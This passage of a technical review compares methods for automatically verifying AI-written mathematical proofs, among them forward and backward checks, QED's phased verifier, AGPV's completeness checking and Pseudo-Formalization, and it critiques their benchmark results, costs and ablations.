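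The published accuracy after that first round, 84.2%, doesn't fit these changes and is probably a misprint. All verifiers supposedly began with the same solutions, and the figures for every other verifier imply a starting accuracy of 47.0%. Adding 41.6 points and subtracting 0.6 gives 88.0%, which also fits the changes in the second round.

More rounds of feedback didn't always help. On AIME24, the number of correct answers was 12 of 30 after the first round of Agentic Verifier's feedback, but fell to 10 after the second and stayed there. The DeepSeek model also finished with 10.

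### Where the gains come from

Compared with the single call, Agentic Verifier has extra training, a planning phase, access to Python, a second agent and a larger budget. In ablations, Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system, which separates the effects of some of these differences.

Without Python, accuracy on MATH500 was 77.4%, so Python accounts for 1.6 points of the 6.6-point gain. On Gaokao2023, it accounts for 2.3 of 5.5 points. Training also seems to matter a good deal, since the untrained version of the system beat the single call by at most 2.6 points on Gaokao2023.

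When Zhang and colleagues ran only one agent, the forward and backward versions were both competitive, and using both agents gave the best results. This was true for choosing solutions and for revising them. But the full system also does about twice as much work as either agent alone:

| Verifier | Tokens per solution | Python calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 2,560 | 0 | 119 s |
| Forward agent | 4,114 | 0.9 | 159 s |
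| Backward agent | 4,235 | 0.7 | 164 s |
| Both agents | 8,349 | 1.6 | 323 s |

For a problem with 128 candidate solutions, checking them all takes about 1.07 million tokens with both agents, against about 330,000 with single calls.

None of the comparisons gives the verifiers equal compute. A test of whether direction matters would compare a forward and a backward agent with two forward agents, which use almost the same compute. This comparison is important because *AgentV-RL* also reports that averaging several runs of the verifier improves its choices. A second run might therefore help even if its direction made no difference. The compute used by both agents would also be enough for three single calls.

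The single call may also have had poor instructions. They told the model not to solve the problem afresh and to use an "expected answer" that the prompt template didn't include. Better instructions might have narrowed the gap.

The tests also put forward checks at a disadvantage, because they count a solution as correct if its final answer is right. A forward check that rejects a right answer because the argument is unsound gets no credit, and may lose credit if the system then picks a wrong answer. This could matter a great deal, since Guo and colleagues found that half of the right answers in their study rested on unsound reasoning. The results therefore leave out faulty arguments that reach right answers, which only a forward check can be expected to catch.

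### A later test of the two directions

*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) compares the two directions more directly, testing each separately and then both together. In its backward check, which comes first, a planning agent sees only the problem and the final answer, and decides which conditions to test. The solution's argument therefore can't influence the plan, although the agent that carries out the plan does see the solution.

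The forward check extracts a sequence of key claims from the solution and tests whether each one follows from the problem and the earlier claims. If the problem requires all solutions or a complete count, completeness becomes one of the claims, so the forward check overlaps with a completeness check.

Both checks can use software to do algebra and test constraints. When a check fails, the system revises either the solution or the plan for the check, because either may be wrong. The system accepts a solution only when the same version passes both checks, so a revised solution must pass both even if the previous version had already passed one.

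Zou and colleagues ran seven model settings from the DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini families on 170 competition problems, which produced 1,190 initial solutions. Of these, 543 had the right answer and 647 did not. Every method started from these same solutions.

| Checks used | Final accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | – | – |
| Backward only | 54.4% | 119 | 15 |
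| Forward only | 61.4% | 210 | 22 |
| Both | 65.7% | 261 | 22 |

Most of the forward check's lead over the backward check comes from one setting, GPT-5.4 mini with its reasoning mode switched off. There, the forward check reached 70.6% and the backward check 29.4%. Across the other six settings, the forward check averaged 59.9% and the backward check 58.6%. Each check did better in three of the seven settings, and they tied in one.

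Combining the two checks gives a more consistent advantage. Using both averaged 64.9% across the same six settings. The combination matched or beat the better single check in six of the full set of seven settings. The exception was a DeepSeek setting, where 88.8% of the problems were solved at the start and the backward check alone finished 0.6 points ahead of the combination.

The result for GPT-5.4 mini also suggests that these figures measure more than error detection. The model's initial accuracy was 22.9% with reasoning off and 50.6% with reasoning on. The forward check raised it from 22.9% to 70.6%, well above the result with reasoning alone. The repeated calls, software and revisions probably gave the model more chances to solve the problem, so a corrected answer doesn't prove that the check found a specific error.

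The order of the checks affects how many corrections are credited to each. In the combined runs, the backward check led to a net gain of 199 right answers and the forward check to a net gain of 40, although the forward check had done better on its own. The backward check always ran first, so it could make the easy corrections before the forward check ran.

Zou and colleagues gave all three versions the same limit on rounds, but did not equalise calls or tokens. On one DeepSeek model, the combined system averaged 28 calls and 534,000 tokens per problem. They don't report these figures for the forward-only and backward-only versions. A forward-only run can presumably stop after one pass, while the combined system needs a pass from each direction, so it would again be natural to compare the combined system with a repeated forward check.

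### Errors that pass both checks

Neither study counts how many errors of each class the forward and backward checks catch. *AgentV-RL* reports the share of correct verdicts for computer code and general-knowledge questions, but not for mathematics. Xue and colleagues sorted 100 wrong answers by class, but their count covers one early method and an old model. A better test would use solutions in which experts have marked the errors, such as those in Hard2Verify. It would record which errors a forward check, a backward check and a repeated forward check each find with the same number of tokens.

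BiVerify's logs allow a rough estimate of how many wrong answers pass both checks. Under its rules, a run ends after exactly one backward and one forward check only if the initial solution passes both. This happened in 421 of the 1,190 runs, and about 81% of those solutions had the right answer. Roughly 80 wrong answers therefore passed both checks at the first attempt, or about 12% of all initially wrong answers.

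In the same figures, about 340 of the 543 initially right answers passed both checks the first time, and the other 200 or so failed at least one. Only 22 of the initially right answers ended up wrong, but the failures led to extra rounds of checking. A filter that discarded every solution after its first failed check would have lost more than a third of these right answers.

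## How is it checked that the stated problem was solved, and solved completely?

A solution can prove the wrong statement, or only part of the right one, even when every step is valid. Reading the steps more carefully doesn't help much with either fault, so structural and completeness checks examine how the solution relates to the problem.

### QED's six phases

An and colleagues designed QED's verifier after watching coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google fail at research problems, and much of its six-phase procedure addresses the failures they saw.

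| Phase | What the verifier checks | What the phase guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Problem statement | Whether the proof establishes exactly what the problem asks | A changed quantifier, such as "for some n" in place of "for every n" |
| 2. Completeness | Whether the proof covers every part of the problem with a real argument | A survey of known results, or a sketch, in place of a proof |
| 3. Citations | Whether each cited result exists and applies | An invented theorem |
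| 4. Subgoals | Whether the parts of the argument add up to the main claim | A missing part, or a circular argument |
| 5. Human rules | Any further criteria from an expert | Faults that the expert wants to exclude |
| 6. Steps | Whether each assertion follows, and whether the hard steps are complete | A full proof of the easy half with a sketch of the hard half |

Phase 6 is a forward check and runs only if the first five phases succeed. The verifier therefore doesn't check the individual steps of a proof of the wrong statement.

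The split is also meant to keep the verifier focused. An and colleagues repeatedly saw a single verifier miss serious errors when it had to check the problem statement, the citations, the structure and every step at once. They give no figures for this, and some evidence from competition problems suggests otherwise. Guo and colleagues found that single calls did better with a longer list of errors to look for. QED only partly separates the jobs. One agent carries out phases 1 to 5, which are five quite different checks, and another carries out phase 6.

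### Comparing the proof with the problem

Phase 1 compares the problem, word by word, with what the proof establishes, which may differ from what it is presented as proving. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) describes two such mismatches from the first round of First Proof. One problem asked for a random process with a given long-run distribution, and ruled out constructions that use this distribution to define the process's moves. A model answered with a Metropolis–Hastings chain, a standard construction that uses the distribution in this way. In some runs, the model also replaced the "interpolation" polynomials in the problem with their ordinary counterparts, and so solved a different problem.

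A word-for-word comparison can show that the word "interpolation" is missing. The forbidden construction is harder to catch because a proof can repeat the problem's wording exactly and still break one of its conditions, so the verifier has to examine what the proof constructs.

Checking a solution against the stated problem can't show whether the right problem was stated. In one QED project, experts asked for a function that satisfied a list of constraints. QED returned one with a complete proof in its first round, but the experts found that it was a degenerate case, which their constraints should have excluded. An and colleagues say in QED's documentation that the experts had initially posed the wrong problem. After the experts strengthened the constraints, QED found a function that satisfied the new ones.

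The first AI proof for Erdős problem 728 settled only one reading of a vague question. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, forum participants identified the intended version, and Kevin Barreto, who had announced the proof the day before, asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to it. The problem now counts as fully solved.

A verifier can ask what the person who posed the problem meant. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which tests models on randomly sampled conjectures, does this for counterexamples by asking a model whether the conjecture's authors might plausibly have meant to exclude the case without saying so. If they did, the counterexample shows only that they misstated the conjecture. A problem's intended meaning can also be lost when someone translates it for a proof assistant, and *From Solvers to Research* notes that the assistant checks a proof only against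 the translated statement.

### Checking citations

QED's prover has to present every outside result in a fixed format, with the exact statement, its source and a check that its conditions hold. The verifier then asks five questions about each citation:

1. Does the web address work?
2. Do the title and authors match?
3. Does the statement appear at the place that the citation gives?
4. Does the wording match the source?
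5. Does the proof apply the result correctly, with all its conditions satisfied?

An and colleagues added this phase because, without a dedicated verifier, a "high percentage" of the citations in research-level proofs by strong models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had some fault. They don't give the percentage.

Checking the address, title and authors can catch an invented paper, but not an invented theorem attributed to a real paper. In First Proof's first round, several answers to a topology problem credited Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel with lemmas that do not exist. To catch this, a verifier must open the source and look for the statement.

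Some false claims come with no citation. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than those in First Proof, write eight proofs for three of the problems. A program extracted 22 citations and matched 16 to real papers. The other six were inconclusive, and none was confirmed to be invented. Yet each of the eight proofs relied on at least one important claim without justifying it.

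One of the problems is to determine whether two probability distributions assign probability zero to the same events. A proof began by asserting that one of them assigns probability zero to the same events as a simpler, well-understood distribution, and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The rest of the proof follows correctly from this assertion, but the assertion is false in three dimensions, the case the problem concerns.

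Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also searched for such claims directly. A program looked for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", and a model then judged whether each sentence it found made an important claim without support. The model flagged five sentences, and all five were real faults, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. In the other four, Gemini had used a real theorem or formula outside the conditions under which it holds, and no such phrase marked the error. Eight proofs are too few to show how common each fault is.

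QED's question about conditions targets this kind of misuse, but it works best when the proof says which theorem it is using and where to find it. Many proofs give only a name, and in the later passes of the test in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, about 60% of citations were named theorems or results. A name alone doesn't tell a verifier where to find the theorem. Barkallah and colleagues told their verifier to "pin the mathematical object, not its name", presumably because one name can stand for different objects in different papers.

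Checking the citations a solution lists also can't reveal a missing one. In First Proof's second round, Abouzaid and colleagues found several solutions that borrowed phrasing from an earlier paper by the problem's author, in places line by line. These solutions also reused the paper's terms and labels but didn't cite it. Three systems solved that problem, so a solution could be mathematically correct and still lack the citation.

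### Subgoals and hard steps

The tree of subgoals in phase 4 is a plan for a proof. The prover puts the main claim at the root and breaks it into smaller claims, each of which it must either prove or break down further. For the equation √(x + 3) = x − 3, the claim "the solution set is {6}" splits into "6 is a solution" and "no other real number is a solution". Solution B tried 6 and stopped, so it would have nothing to put under the second claim.

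The verifier checks that the tree has no cycles, which would make the argument circular, and no disconnected claims. It also checks that the smaller claims together imply the larger one, and that the conditions of every cited theorem appear as subgoals.

A gap can remain even when every listed subgoal has a proof. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee describe a First Proof problem about smoothing a surface with corners, in which a model correctly showed that smoothing works near each corner but never checked that the local pieces fit together where they overlap. A subgoal tree that listed only the corners would look complete, so the verifier would have to detect that a subgoal about the overlaps was missing. In *pAI/MSc*, a report on a system that drafts research papers, Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) similarly warn that their structural checks stop an obviously incomplete draft from counting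 as a success but can't certify that its content is correct.

In phase 6, the verifier records each assertion with its justification and the claims it depends on, and marks it as pass, fail or uncertain. The prover must tag every original, non-trivial step and write it out in full, without words such as "clearly". The verifier decides independently which steps are hard and compares its list with the tags. If a hard step has no tag, the prover may have glossed over it. The verifier also flags tags on routine steps, because tagging everything would also hide the hard steps.

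Phase 5 played no part in the published results, because the experts added no rules.

### What 17 accepted proofs can show

An and colleagues took 214 proofs from runs of QED on 18 research projects, with GPT-5.5 as the verifier. The verifier accepted 17 of the proofs, and experts upheld all 17.

A verifier could accept 17 proofs, none of them wrong, and still have a fairly high error rate. If a share p of its accepted proofs were wrong, and the cases were independent, the chance of finding no wrong proof among 17 would be (1 − p)¹⁷, which falls to 5% when p is about 16%. The result therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that at most about one accepted proof in six is wrong.

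The cases were probably not independent. An and colleagues list 13 successful runs in QED's more elaborate mode, and ten come from a single project in fluid dynamics. A verifier that judges one of these proofs correctly is likely to do well on the others. In the extreme case, the verifier would judge either all the proofs in a project correctly or none of them. If the 17 proofs came from the five projects that QED solved, there would then be only five independent cases, and the upper bound would be about 45%.

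We also don't know how many valid proofs the verifier rejected. It rejected 197 candidates, and An and colleagues report no expert review of them. Many were probably flawed drafts, since the prover revises its proof after a rejection and the verifier then checks the new version. But the verifier accepted only 8% of candidates, so it may be avoiding false acceptances partly by rejecting valid proofs.

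GPT-5.5 also wrote the 214 proofs. In their earliest attempts, An and colleagues found that a model judging its own proofs, even in a separate call, often missed subtle flaws. QED's phases may have made up for this weakness, or GPT-5.5 may be a better verifier than the earlier models. Checking each of the 214 proofs with a single GPT-5.5 call would help distinguish these explanations, but the study doesn't include that test.

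### Ablations on two problems

An and colleagues also removed individual parts of QED and reran it on two probability problems it had solved. Without the fixed citation format, the prover sometimes misstated a theorem and so used it invalidly. Without the citation check, one attempt relied on a theorem that appears only in unpublished research notes, which readers couldn't check, though the theorem may well be true. Without the tags for hard steps, the prover only sketched a proof of the harder of two bounds.

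When QED ran without a separate planning agent, the prover kept changing its strategy and solved neither problem. GPT-5.5 Pro, working alone, attempted each problem five times, and all ten attempts left out essential steps.

The ablations show that these failures happen without the rules, but not how often the verifier catches them. An and colleagues chose the two problems because QED had solved them, and they describe the failures but don't count them. Removing the citation format or the tags also changed how the prover wrote, so the effect isn't due to the verifier alone. An and colleagues did not test QED without the comparison with the problem statement, without the subgoal tree, or with all six phases in one call. They kept the ablations small because experts have to read every proof.

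### Turning completeness into a claim

Missing cases are easier to study in problems that ask for all solutions, because a reference answer shows what is missing. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a system called AGPV that checks completeness in such problems as one more claim in the argument.

In AGPV, an agent first turns the solution into an ordered list of key claims. Many come from the solution's own steps, but some come from the problem's goal. If the problem asks for all solutions, a full count or a global optimum, the list should include a claim that nothing is missing, even if the solution doesn't include one. Another agent checks the claims in order, using Python where it helps, and stops at the first failure because later claims may depend on the faulty one. AGPV then reworks the solution from that point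 and draws up or updates the list for the next round, for up to three rounds.

In the paper's main example, a problem asks for all real roots of an equation, and the solution gives 2 and −1. Substitution confirms both numbers. But the solution's argument includes the equation x² = 4, and its claim to have found every solution of that equation is false because it omits −2. An equation such as (x² − 4)(x + 1) = 0 would produce this error.

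### The reliability argument

Zou and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, a solution that passes every check is correct and complete. P denotes the problem's conditions, and c₁, …, cₙ denote the key claims.

- **Reliable checking:** a claim passes only if it follows from P and the claims before it.
- **Coverage:** each requirement of the problem, such as "the list of roots is complete", follows from at least one of the claims.

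If the checking is reliable, c₁ follows from P. Since c₂ follows from P and c₁, it also follows from P alone, and by induction so does every other claim. Coverage then means that the problem's requirements also follow from P.

The induction is routine, so whether the conclusion holds depends on the assumptions. A model lists the claims to check and may leave out the completeness claim. Even if the list includes that claim, the check may be too weak to establish it.

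One problem asks for every possible remainder when n!/((n + 1)(n + 2)), rounded down, is divided by 32, where n is any positive integer. The right answer is the 16 even remainders, but the model Qwen3.6-35B gave only seven. AGPV computed the remainders for n = 1 to 50 and added four more. It then checked the new list of 11 by computing the same range again, and accepted the incomplete list because the two results matched.

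But n = 51 gives 28, which wasn't on the list, and four other remainders were missing too. The last of the five first appears at n = 87, so a somewhat longer search would have found them all. It still couldn't have shown that odd remainders never occur, because proving that takes an argument that covers every n.

When there are finitely many possibilities, enumerating them can show whether a solution is complete. In one problem, the task is to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 in a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20. One solution wrongly ruled out placing 6 next to 1 and gave a count of 28. AGPV checked all the orderings and found 56 valid arrangements, and the revised solution included the missing ones.

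Zou and colleagues also examined seven answers that listed some valid integers but left out others. The answers covered three problems. AGPV identified specific missing values in five of the seven in its first round, and ended with complete, correct answers in four.

### How well AGPV works

Zou and colleagues tested AGPV on 170 competition problems with four models from DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI, with their reasoning modes switched off. Average accuracy rose from 42.2% to 63.8%. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own solution, was the best of the seven other methods, at 50.3%. AGPV corrected 152 of the 393 wrong answers and made five of the 287 right ones wrong.

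AGPV also used more tokens than Self-Refine, about 89,000 per problem compared with about 36,000 on one DeepSeek model. When both methods were limited to 40,000 tokens, Self-Refine led 59.4% to 54.7%. AGPV overtook it at about 61,000 tokens and led 65.9% to 61.8% at 90,000.

AGPV improves accuracy but still accepts many wrong answers. It accepted 52.1% of the original solutions at the first check, and 75.4% of those had the right final answer. These figures imply that it accepted about 87 of the 393 solutions with wrong final answers (22%) and rejected about 20 of the 287 with right ones (7%). BiVerify, which checks both forward and backward, accepted a smaller share of wrong answers at the first attempt, about 12%, but more than a third of the right ones failed at least one check. The two studies used different models, which may explain part of the difference.

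The ablations used a newer version of DeepSeek's Flash model, because the version from the main tests was no longer available. Each variant ran on all 170 problems:

| Version of AGPV | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 77.1% | 154,000 |
| Continues past the first error | 74.1% | 227,000 |
| No explicit instruction to check for omissions | 72.4% | 198,000 |
| Keeps the first plan in every round | 76.5% | 128,000 |
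| No mathematical tools | 67.1% | 55,000 |
| No list of key claims | 71.8% | 245,000 |
| No summary of the evidence for the corrector | 75.9% | 193,000 |

Removing the tools lowered the score the most. Removing the instruction to check for omissions lowered it by 4.7 points, or eight problems, which is weak evidence that the instruction helps. In the paper's example of its effect, the correct answer was {1, 2, 3}, and without the instruction AGPV added 4 and 5. This is a strange example because the error was not an omission, so the instruction may make the checks more careful in general.

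### Complete answers and complete arguments

AGPV formally defines completeness in terms of the answer, not the argument for it. Solution B gives {6}, the complete set of solutions to √(x + 3) = x − 3. The claim that no solution is missing follows from the problem's conditions, so it can pass the check even though Solution B never argues for it. In a proof problem, this definition would defeat the purpose of the check, because any true theorem follows from its conditions whether or not the solution proves it.

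In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) check the argument as well as the final answer. They compare the style of correct proofs, such as how concise they are, so they first filter out incorrect ones. All their problems have known final answers. A solution must pass two checks, both of which use the open model gpt-oss-120B. An answer check compares the final answer with the known one, and a completeness verifier tests whether each step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact.

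To test the filter, Petrov and colleagues compared its verdicts on 200 solutions with those of GPT-5.4, a stronger model:

| Check | Agreement with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Answer check alone | 73.0% |
| Completeness verifier alone | 88.0% |
| Both | 91.5% |

The combination does better because each check catches faulty solutions that the other accepts. Adding the completeness verifier to the answer check reduced disagreements with GPT-5.4 from 54 to 17. Since an extra check can only turn acceptances into rejections, at least 37 solutions had the right answer but an argument that both the completeness verifier and GPT-5.4 rejected. Adding the answer check to the completeness verifier reduced disagreements from 24 to 17, so at least seven solutions passed the completeness verifier but had a wrong answer.

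Petrov and colleagues then read the 17 remaining disagreements themselves. The filter was right in four and GPT-5.4 in 13, which puts the filter's accuracy at 93.5%. That figure is correct only if the two models were right whenever they agreed, and nobody reviewed those cases.

Ten of the filter's 13 errors were false acceptances, in which the completeness verifier passed a solution that left out an important step. Most of these solutions used a method that could plausibly have worked if completed. This may explain why the verifier missed the gap, since a model that can work out the missing step may fail to detect that the solution omits it.

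The other three errors were false rejections. Two of the solutions reused an argument for a similar case, and the verifier rejected them for not explaining the similarity. The third answered a geometry problem that someone had rephrased incorrectly. The solution correctly identified the misplaced point, but it needed an extra assumption to recover the intended problem, and the verifier rejected it as incomplete.

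The verdict also depends on how much of the reasoning is written down. Petrov and colleagues told 11 models to make their proofs as short as they could, and the share of solutions that passed the filter fell by a median of 10.9 percentage points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate model under ordinary instructions, it fell by 31.7 points. The models had skipped important steps or stated them without proof. A completeness verifier can't tell from the text alone whether a model omitted a step it had worked out or never found the step.

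## What is gained by checking a proof in parts?

Forward, backward, structural and completeness checks each address a different question, but all of them cover the whole solution. A verifier can also judge one step, paragraph or lemma at a time, so that each call involves less text and fewer distractions. But a step may depend on something several pages earlier, which the verifier also needs to see. The main designs differ in how they supply that information.

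### Tracing the premises of a step

In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) show the verifier only the earlier steps that a step relies on, called its premises. The premises must be enough to check the step, and removing any one of them must make the check impossible.

Solution C to √(x + 3) = x − 3 has five steps:

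1. Squaring both sides gives x + 3 = (x − 3)².
2. (x − 3)² = x² − 9.
3. Therefore x² − x − 12 = 0.
4. Therefore x = 4 or x = −3.
5. If x were −3, then x − 3 would be negative, so the answer is 4.

Step 3 has steps 1 and 2 as its premises, and step 4 has only step 3. Mukherjee and colleagues call step 2 a native error because it is wrong in itself. They call steps 3 to 5 accumulation errors because they are sound inferences from a false starting point.

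In one method, a model first lists the premises of every step. It then checks each step's calculations on their own and its logic against the premises. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and marks a sound step as an accumulation error if any of its premises is wrong.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on school and competition problems, using labels from the model o1-preview. Two of them reviewed 71 samples and disagreed with four of the premise labels and five of the error labels. Llama 3.1 70B found about 97% of the premises, and GPT-4o found 90% to 94%.

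The table shows how often two models correctly labelled steps in grade-school solutions with wrong final answers. "All" means the model was given every earlier step, and "premises" means it was given only the steps it had listed as premises.

| Type of step | Llama 3.1 70B, all | Llama 3.1 70B, premises | GPT-4o, all | GPT-4o, premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8% | 88.8% | 95.8% | 94.2% |
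| Native error | 60.9% | 75.3% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| Accumulation error | 12.0% | 57.5% | 13.2% | 44.9% |

The large gain on accumulation errors matters least for judging a solution, because one native error is enough to make the solution invalid. Much of this gain also comes from the program, which determines whether a mistake carries over, so the model doesn't have to. The gains on native errors are smaller, at 14 points for Llama and 7 for GPT-4o.

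Less context may not explain all of those gains either. The model that saw every earlier step chose among four labels in one call, while the model given premises answered separate questions about calculation and logic.

### The size of a part and the context around it

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (*Graph of Verification*) treat the size of each part and the amount of earlier text shown with it as separate choices. They argue that small parts with minimal premises suit highly structured reasoning, while larger parts with more context suit ordinary prose.

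The structured test uses triangles of numbers. A program writes a row of four-digit numbers, adds each neighbouring pair to make the next row, and continues until one number is left. In about half of the triangles, it then changes one digit of one sum. The verifier has to accept the correct triangles and find the first error in the others. The score is the harmonic mean of its success rates on the two tasks.

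When Qwen2.5-72B checked the whole triangle in a single call, it scored 99.6% with two starting numbers, which require one addition, and 49.5% with eight, which require 28. When it checked one addition per call and saw only the two numbers involved, it scored 98.1%. In the single call, the model appeared to go through the equations one by one in its written reasoning, but it still missed errors that it could find when it saw the additions separately.

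A calculator could check these sums, and each depends on only two numbers. Written solutions are harder to divide. For these, Fang and colleagues check one paragraph at a time, show the verifier all the earlier paragraphs, and stop at the first error. They tested this on ProcessBench, a set of model-written solutions in which people marked the first incorrect step. Qwen2.5-72B had these scores:

| Method | Grade school | Competition | Olympiad |
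|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 75.6% | 60.7% | 48.9% |
| Premises only | 74.1% | 66.5% | – |
| Paragraphs, with all earlier text | 80.3% | 75.2% | 62.2% |

Fang and colleagues attribute their method's lead over the premises-only method to errors in extracting premises. The evidence for this is weak. They took the premises-only method's scores from Mukherjee and colleagues' reply to reviewers and didn't run the method. When Mukherjee and colleagues replaced the premises listed by GPT-4o with the reference premises, its accuracy rose by at most 3.5 points across four datasets. Imperfect premises therefore lowered accuracy only slightly on those problems, though they may lower it more in longer or less orderly solutions.

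### Modules with explicit premises

Pseudo-Formalization, which Barkallah and colleagues introduced in 2026, rewrites a proof into modules before checking it. Each module has premises, a conclusion and a proof of that conclusion. The modules are still written in ordinary mathematical prose, so they can cite a known theorem or use a standard technique without the formal definitions that Lean would need.

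A dependency graph and a scope forest connect the modules. The dependency graph records which modules use the conclusions of which others. Like QED's tree of subgoals, it must not contain a cycle. The scope forest records which assumptions carry over from one module to another. If a section begins "let S be a vector space", the lemmas inside it inherit that assumption without repeating it. Each module has at most one parent in the forest, so it can't inherit conflicting assumptions from two places.

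Solution A to √(x + 3) = x − 3 shows why explicit premises help. One module would have the premise that x satisfies the equation and the conclusion that x is 1 or 6. The final module would use this result to conclude that the solutions are 1 and 6. But the result applies only to a number known to be a solution, and the final module never shows that 1 is a solution. The original solution doesn't state this premise, so it is easy to overlook.

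The system works in four stages:

1. **Translation.** A model rewrites the proof as modules. Its instructions forbid it to repair or strengthen the argument, so a gap in the original should remain a gap.
2. **Repair.** Further calls compare the modules with the original proof. If a module claims more or less than the original, or adds an argument, the model rewrites the proof. For competition proofs, it gets at most three attempts in total.
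3. **Block verification.** A separate call checks each module. It sees the module, the assumptions that the module inherits, and the statements of the results that the module uses. It takes those results as true, because other calls check them.
4. **Calibration.** A final call compares the objections with the original proof and turns them into a verdict, according to how strict the user wants to be. A referee may want to know about every small gap, for instance, while someone choosing among solutions may not.

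The whole process can run several times. Barkallah and colleagues then use pessimistic aggregation, which rejects a proof if any run rejects it.

### A strengthened claim in an olympiad proof

A model's solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is about functions on the rational numbers, contains the kind of error that modules are meant to expose. The solution first shows that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later lemma wrongly treats this as proof that all nonzero numbers in S have the same sign.

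The second claim is stronger. The set {1, −2} contains no number together with its negative, but it has one positive and one negative member. The two claims are some distance apart in the full solution, so a reader who only roughly remembers the first could mistake them for the same claim.

In the rewritten proof, the exact statement of the earlier result appears next to the lemma that uses it. The block verifier compared the two and rejected the lemma. This worked only because the translation preserved the mistake. If the model had silently corrected the lemma, or had copied the stronger claim back into the earlier result, the lemma would have looked sound.

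### What the theorem on context length assumes

Barkallah and colleagues prove that, for a well-divided proof, the length of text needed for each check doesn't depend on the length of the proof. If the premises, conclusion and proof of every module have length at most L, and the scope forest is at most D levels deep, then the input for checking one module has length at most a constant times L(L + D + 1). A proof with n modules needs n such calls.

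The bound holds because a module depends on a limited number of other modules and results, each of which contributes text of limited length. It inherits assumptions from at most D other modules, and it can use at most L results because naming each one takes at least one character.

The theorem assumes that someone has already divided the proof into short modules without changing its meaning, and that the time for checking a module grows no faster than the length of the input. It does not guarantee that the verdicts are right. Barkallah and colleagues expect better verdicts because models often do worse on long inputs, but that is an empirical claim. The first assumption at least seems realistic for competition proofs, because on Hard2Verify the average input for a block check didn't grow with the length of the original proof.

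### Results on competition and research proofs

Barkallah and colleagues compared their system, Pseudo-Formalization, with a single call that labels all the steps, using GPT-5.4 mini for both on the competition solutions in Hard2Verify. After eight runs, Pseudo-Formalization had found about as many incorrect steps as the single calls but had wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. It also found every error in a larger share of the flawed proofs.

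The advantage is less clear for verdicts on whole proofs. Pseudo-Formalization identified more of the flawed proofs, but its precision, the share of rejected proofs that are flawed, wasn't consistently higher than the single call's. One false objection is enough to reject a valid proof, so removing a second or third doesn't change the verdict. The 28% reduction is therefore more useful to someone revising a proof than to someone who needs only a yes or no.

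The verifier received the uncorrected versions of the 100 research papers that were later corrected, and had to name the lemma, theorem or proposition that contained the error. Pseudo-Formalization found more of the errors than single calls did and raised fewer objections that matched no known error, but it still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

The labels have two weaknesses. A verifier gets credit for naming the right lemma even if its reason is wrong. The authors may also have left other errors unmentioned, so some of the unmatched objections could be correct. On a subset of 35 papers, Pseudo-Formalization also did better than single calls with GPT-5.4 nano and the full GPT-5.4, which suggests that its advantage isn't limited to one size of model.

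The 16 refereed solutions from First Proof's second round provide a stricter test, because the verifier also has to explain what is wrong. These were the results for one run of GPT-5.5:

| Method | Share of the 24 errors found | Share of objections that matched an error |
|---|---|---|
| Single call on the whole proof | 54% | 76% |
| Pseudo-Formalization | 66% | 77% |

With more runs, the share found by Pseudo-Formalization rose to 71%, while the share found by single calls barely changed.

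After one run, the system found about three more errors than the single call, 16 against 13. GPT-5.5 also decided which objections matched errors the referees had found. Barkallah and colleagues reviewed eight of the system's objections that GPT-5.5 had counted as matches, and disagreed with two. If a quarter of all the system's matches were wrong and all the single call's were right, the system's lead would disappear. Barkallah and colleagues didn't report a similar review of the single call's matches, so the size of the real difference is uncertain.

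Pseudo-Formalization is also expensive. Eight runs on Hard2Verify cost $264, and eight runs of single calls cost $30. For the research papers, the costs were $772 and $76. One run of Pseudo-Formalization therefore costs at least as much as eight single calls per proof. But making more single calls doesn't match its results, because the extra calls add false objections as well as finding errors. On both sets, Pseudo-Formalization had higher precision than single calls that found the same share of errors.

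### What the ablations say about splitting

Barkallah and colleagues removed parts of the system and tested each version on Hard2Verify. They compared the results with those of a single call on the original solution.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| No check of the rewrite against the original | Better than the single call, slightly worse than the full system |
| One call on the whole rewritten proof | Better than the single call, worse than the full system |
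| No review of the objections | Worse than the single call |
| One call per original step, with the whole solution visible | Fewer false objections than the single call, but also fewer errors found |
| One call per original step, with only that step and the problem visible | Far worse than every other version |

Splitting the work into many calls doesn't explain the system's advantage. The fourth version made about as many calls per solution as block verification (9.3 against 9.9), but it needed six runs, or about 56 calls, to find as many errors as a single call did. Rewriting the proof helped even without splitting, and splitting the rewritten proof helped further.

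The review of objections is essential, but the ablation doesn't show which part of it matters. In the full system, the calibrator rejects objections that don't apply to the original proof, grades the original steps again, and can report errors that the block checks missed. The version without a review lacks all three. Part of the full system's success may therefore come from another reading of the whole solution, this time with a list of suspected errors.

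The fourth version's result seems to conflict with the gains Fang and colleagues found from checking paragraphs, but the settings were quite different. They mostly used older and weaker models, showed only the text before each paragraph, and needed to find only the first error. GPT-5.4 mini could already find most of the errors in a competition solution in one call, so there was less to gain from dividing the solution.

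### Writing out each step

A verifier can also test a step by trying to fill in its details. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) describes an agent that tries to write a longer derivation reaching the same conclusion by the same route. If the agent can't, the step may contain a gap.

The agent sorts everything that supports the step into three groups:

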